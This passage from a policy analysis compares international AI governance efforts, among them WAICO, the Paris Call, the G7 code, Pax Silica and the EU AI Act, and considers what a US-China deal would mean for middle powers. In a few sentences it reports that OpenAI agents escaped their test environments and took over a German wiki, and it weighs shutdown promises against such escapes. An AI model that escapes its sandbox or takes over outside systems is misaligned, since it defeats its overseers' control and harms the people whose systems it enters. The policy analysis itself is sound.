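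Critics see WAICO as a rival bloc. SESEC reads it as part of a long Chinese effort to build an alternative to existing governance rather than accept other countries' rules. At the meeting that Tanner and colleagues describe, some participants said WAICO was more about optics than clear commitments, and complained that it had few African members. The criticism about commitments is fair, but the one about Africa is wrong, since ten of the 29 original signatories were African.

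WAICO can supplement the UN and compete with Western groups at the same time. Much depends on which tests its members adopt. In July the Chinese think tank CAICT, whose safety benchmark covers deception and loss of control, invited organisations worldwide to pool their methods for evaluating models. WAICO would have a rival standard if its members recognised CAICT's certificates and refused other countries' results. Accepting results from several laboratories would instead give developing countries more choice.

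### The Paris Call

Emmanuel Macron hosted leaders and AI executives on 9 November 2026 to agree the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments and ten companies as signatories. A day later, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) added Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone, bringing the total to nine governments, but left out one company, Japan's Sakana AI, without explanation.

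OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed Macron's Paris Call. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* that Google, Meta, the United States and China did not, although US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussions. No Chinese developer is listed among the signatories or the non-signatories, whereas the Chinese developer Zhipu joined the Seoul commitments.

The developers' most specific promise is to build ways to shut down models they control, "including during training and internal use". This goes further than the Seoul commitments, which left it unclear whether internal use counted. The promise would have covered OpenAI's agents when they escaped from their test environments, but the company would still have had to notice the escape before shutting them down. It does not cover open-weight models once other people have copies. For those models, developers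 only "acknowledge" the risk that someone will remove the safeguards.

Other passages are less demanding than they look:

- Signatories commit to "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise. No US federal authority has set a binding safety standard for frontier models, so the promise adds little to what American companies must do at home.
- Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate". The text has no common risk limit that an evaluator could apply.
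- Signatories commit to reporting, information sharing and early warning on serious incidents. But the text sets no deadline for a report, and it leaves open "whether a cooperation mechanism would help".
- Governments recognise that the law should make clear who is responsible for large-scale damage, including across borders. The EU dropped its own proposal for an AI liability law in 2025.

The Canadian version calls for urgent results in transparency, incident reporting and risk management. The Élysée's version, *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), adds "verification" but does not establish a body to carry it out.

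A few weeks earlier, AI and technology companies signed a purely American alternative after a meeting at the White House. Euronews' *AI executives sign accord to 'self-police' after White House meeting* (2026) describes the accord as "morally binding". A company that breaks this accord or the Paris Call risks little more than embarrassment.

### The G7 code and the Council of Europe convention

The G7, which includes the United States but not China, adopted a voluntary code of conduct for advanced AI in October 2023 under its Hiroshima process. Developers who follow the code test for risks throughout a model's life, report incidents and invest in security. Since 2025 companies have been able to describe how they do this in a questionnaire, and the OECD publishes the answers. About twenty organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, took part in the first round, but no leading Chinese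 developer did.

Because companies answer the same questions, a customer or journalist can see when one developer describes outside testing in detail and another writes a paragraph about its values. But the OECD does not inspect models to check the answers, and a company can stop reporting. The G7 updated the framework in May 2026 to use more sources of data, but Tanner and colleagues note that the leaders did not mention the process in their declarations at the Évian summit the following month. It may continue without their attention, but companies will feel less pressure to take part.

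The Council of Europe's convention would create firmer duties, but it has not taken effect because too few signatories have ratified it. The European Commission's *Annexes to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025) accompanied the June 2025 proposal that the EU conclude the convention. The EU has since ratified it, but no other signatory had done so by October 2026. Even once the convention takes effect, its main duties would not bind the United States, which has signed it, unless the US also ratifies it.

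### American partnerships

The US government rejects global AI governance but builds coalitions around AI. In December 2025 the State Department launched Pax Silica, a partnership to secure supplies of chips, AI equipment and rare earths. Ten partners, including Germany, the Netherlands and the EU, joined at its second summit in June 2026, bringing the total to 24. The United States and 34 other countries also signed a statement at the summit supporting a pro-growth approach to AI.

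Neither text sets a safety standard for models. The part most useful for such a standard may be a pilot project in Panama's ports, where customs officers would use a digital system to confirm where chips and minerals come from. The project is meant to speed up shipments. But inspectors would need a reliable record of where advanced chips go to enforce a limit on computing power, so Pax Silica could produce a tool for an agreement that the US government doesn't want.

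Several participants at the meeting that Tanner and colleagues summarise doubted that Pax Silica had much to offer, because it has no public roadmap and little money. Many members wanted assurances that they would keep access to American frontier models. They had reason to worry, since the June export controls on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos had applied to allies too.

### How far the EU's AI Act reaches

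The EU has no developer to match the leading American and Chinese ones, but it has about 450 million consumers. The AI Act applies to any company that puts a model on the EU market, wherever it trained the model. Developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce serious risks, secure the model against theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can order a model off the market.

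An American developer that earned $4 billion a year in Europe would almost certainly comply with a European rule that cost it $200 million. Customers elsewhere are more likely to benefit when it is hard for the developer to keep a separate version for Europe. A developer trains a large model once, so a study of whether the model can help make weapons applies in every market, but the developer can easily vary labels, features and release dates by region. European law is therefore better at spreading knowledge about a model than at controlling when people in other countries get the model.

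There is some evidence that foreign developers have adjusted to the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed the EU's code of practice, a detailed guide to meeting the Act's duties on general-purpose models. Its safety chapter requires developers of the most capable models to send regulators a risk framework and a report on each model. The Act also requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, which few had done voluntarily. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and no Chinese company was among the initial signatories. Meta refused to sign, so it must show that it complies with the Act in another way.

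It is harder to show that the Act has made any model safer. Many of these companies already had safety frameworks because of the Seoul commitments, and California now requires them too. There seems to be no public case of a developer abandoning a model worldwide because of the Act. Meta instead excluded people and companies based in the EU from its licences for several Llama models that handle images, and left the models unchanged elsewhere. It blamed unpredictable European regulation, and data protection law was probably a bigger reason than the AI Act.

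Other governments may also copy the EU's AI law. South Korea and Vietnam have passed AI laws that, like the EU's, put heavier duties on riskier systems. This similarity alone does not prove European influence, because regulators have long sorted products by risk. Vietnam joined WAICO after passing its law, so a country can regulate AI along European lines and still join a Chinese-led organisation.

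Europe has the least influence over developers that earn little there. A Chinese company that gives away its model's weights might have only $5 million in European sales, so it would lose almost nothing by leaving. The Commission could order websites in Europe to remove the model, but people could download it from sites elsewhere. The Act also exempts military uses and, in general, research and testing before a model goes on the market, so it is doubtful that the Act covered the OpenAI agents that took over a German wiki.

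The EU also postponed its requirements for high-risk AI systems in 2026, by 16 months to December 2027, after European companies, several member governments and the Trump administration pressed for lighter rules. Another reason for the delay was that the European standards companies were supposed to follow were not ready. Standards bodies approved the first of them only this summer.

The postponed duties cover software that screens job applicants, assigns work or rates employees, so the delay affects employment protections more than the regulation of frontier risk. A warehouse worker in Poland who is rated by software must wait until the end of 2027 for protections originally due in August 2026. The duties on general-purpose models stayed in place, and the Act's transparency rules took effect in August.

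### Clubs and rivals

| | Members | Obligation | Who checks | Frontier developers covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI summits | Both powers at Bletchley and New Delhi | None that binds | Nobody | Most leading American ones and Zhipu, through the companies' Seoul commitments |
| WAICO | 38 founding members, with China but not the United States | Cooperation and training | Nobody yet | None |
| Paris Call | Nine governments, without either power | Voluntary promises on testing, shutdown and information sharing | Independent evaluators, "where appropriate" | OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft |
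| G7 code | G7, with the United States but not China | Voluntary practices and reports | Readers of the published reports | Several leading American ones |
| Council of Europe convention | 21 signatories, with the United States but not China | Binding once in force | Each party's own oversight body | Only through national law |
| Pax Silica | 24 signatories, with the United States but not China | Non-binding cooperation on supply chains | Nobody | None |
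| EU AI Act | 27 EU countries | Binding law | The European Commission and national authorities | Any that puts a model on the EU market |

The EU AI Act is the only fully developed club standard among these initiatives, since it combines a limited membership with duties and penalties. The Paris Call and the G7 code are looser club standards, whose members accept similar practices but face few consequences for ignoring them. The Council of Europe's convention will become a club standard if enough countries ratify it.

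WAICO and Pax Silica are rival groups, but neither has a rule for AI models that conflicts with the other's. Kazakhstan belongs to both, and Kenya has joined WAICO while remaining in the Western-led testing network. These countries would find it much harder to stay in both camps if each camp required its own test or banned the other's technology.

A real split is most likely in standards for AI agents, and some participants at the July meeting expected one. If WAICO members required agents to identify themselves using a Chinese system and Pax Silica members required an American one, a Kazakh railway that deals with both sides would have to buy two systems or choose a side. That would be costly, but it would be more a trade problem than a safety problem unless the two systems could not exchange warnings.

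Coalitions that do not include both the United States and China have obtained information and, in Europe's case, created enforceable duties for American companies. None has persuaded the two powers to hold back a model together. Standards for reporting, testing methods and consumer protection therefore do not fully depend on the two countries, but limits on training and release largely do.

### What a two-power deal would mean for everyone else

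Middle powers would gain if the United States and China agreed to withhold dangerous models, because they would avoid much of the harm without giving up a frontier developer of their own. They could also lose access to technology they rely on. To keep the strongest models away from criminals, a deal might limit access to a few trusted customers, most of them American or Chinese. A bank in Toronto would then wait longer than one in New York for access to a model that could find its security flaws, while attackers might already have a similar open-weight model.

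*AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance* (Chan, 2026) reports that Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, took the Fable and Mythos episode as a reason to "build out and diversify". Canada had already announced a plan to help like-minded countries develop an alternative to the big AI companies. An alternative could be useful without matching the most advanced models. For example, a slightly older model that Canada controls could keep a tax office running through an American export ban, although it would not find the newest security flaws.

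Buying from China is another option. Tanner and colleagues note that some companies are turning to Chinese models where American ones are expensive or hard to get. Open weights make sudden exclusion less likely, because a government that has downloaded a model can keep using it. But the next version may not be free if Beijing restricts exports of its best models. A US-China deal on open weights could also close off this option.

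In return for supporting a US-China deal, middle powers could ask for a warning within hours if an escaped agent enters their systems, which the US-China channel does not guarantee them. They could also ask for their cyber defenders to have early access to any model that the two powers hold back. Finally, they could ask for a say in which models count as dangerous, so that the two powers cannot use safety as an excuse to divide the market.

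ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Japan supplies many of the materials. Both governments have restricted exports of chipmaking equipment since 2023, largely at Washington's request. A limit on computing power would depend on their help for as long as it lasted. The Netherlands and Japan could make early warnings and defensive access a condition of that help, preferably before Washington and Beijing agree on a text.
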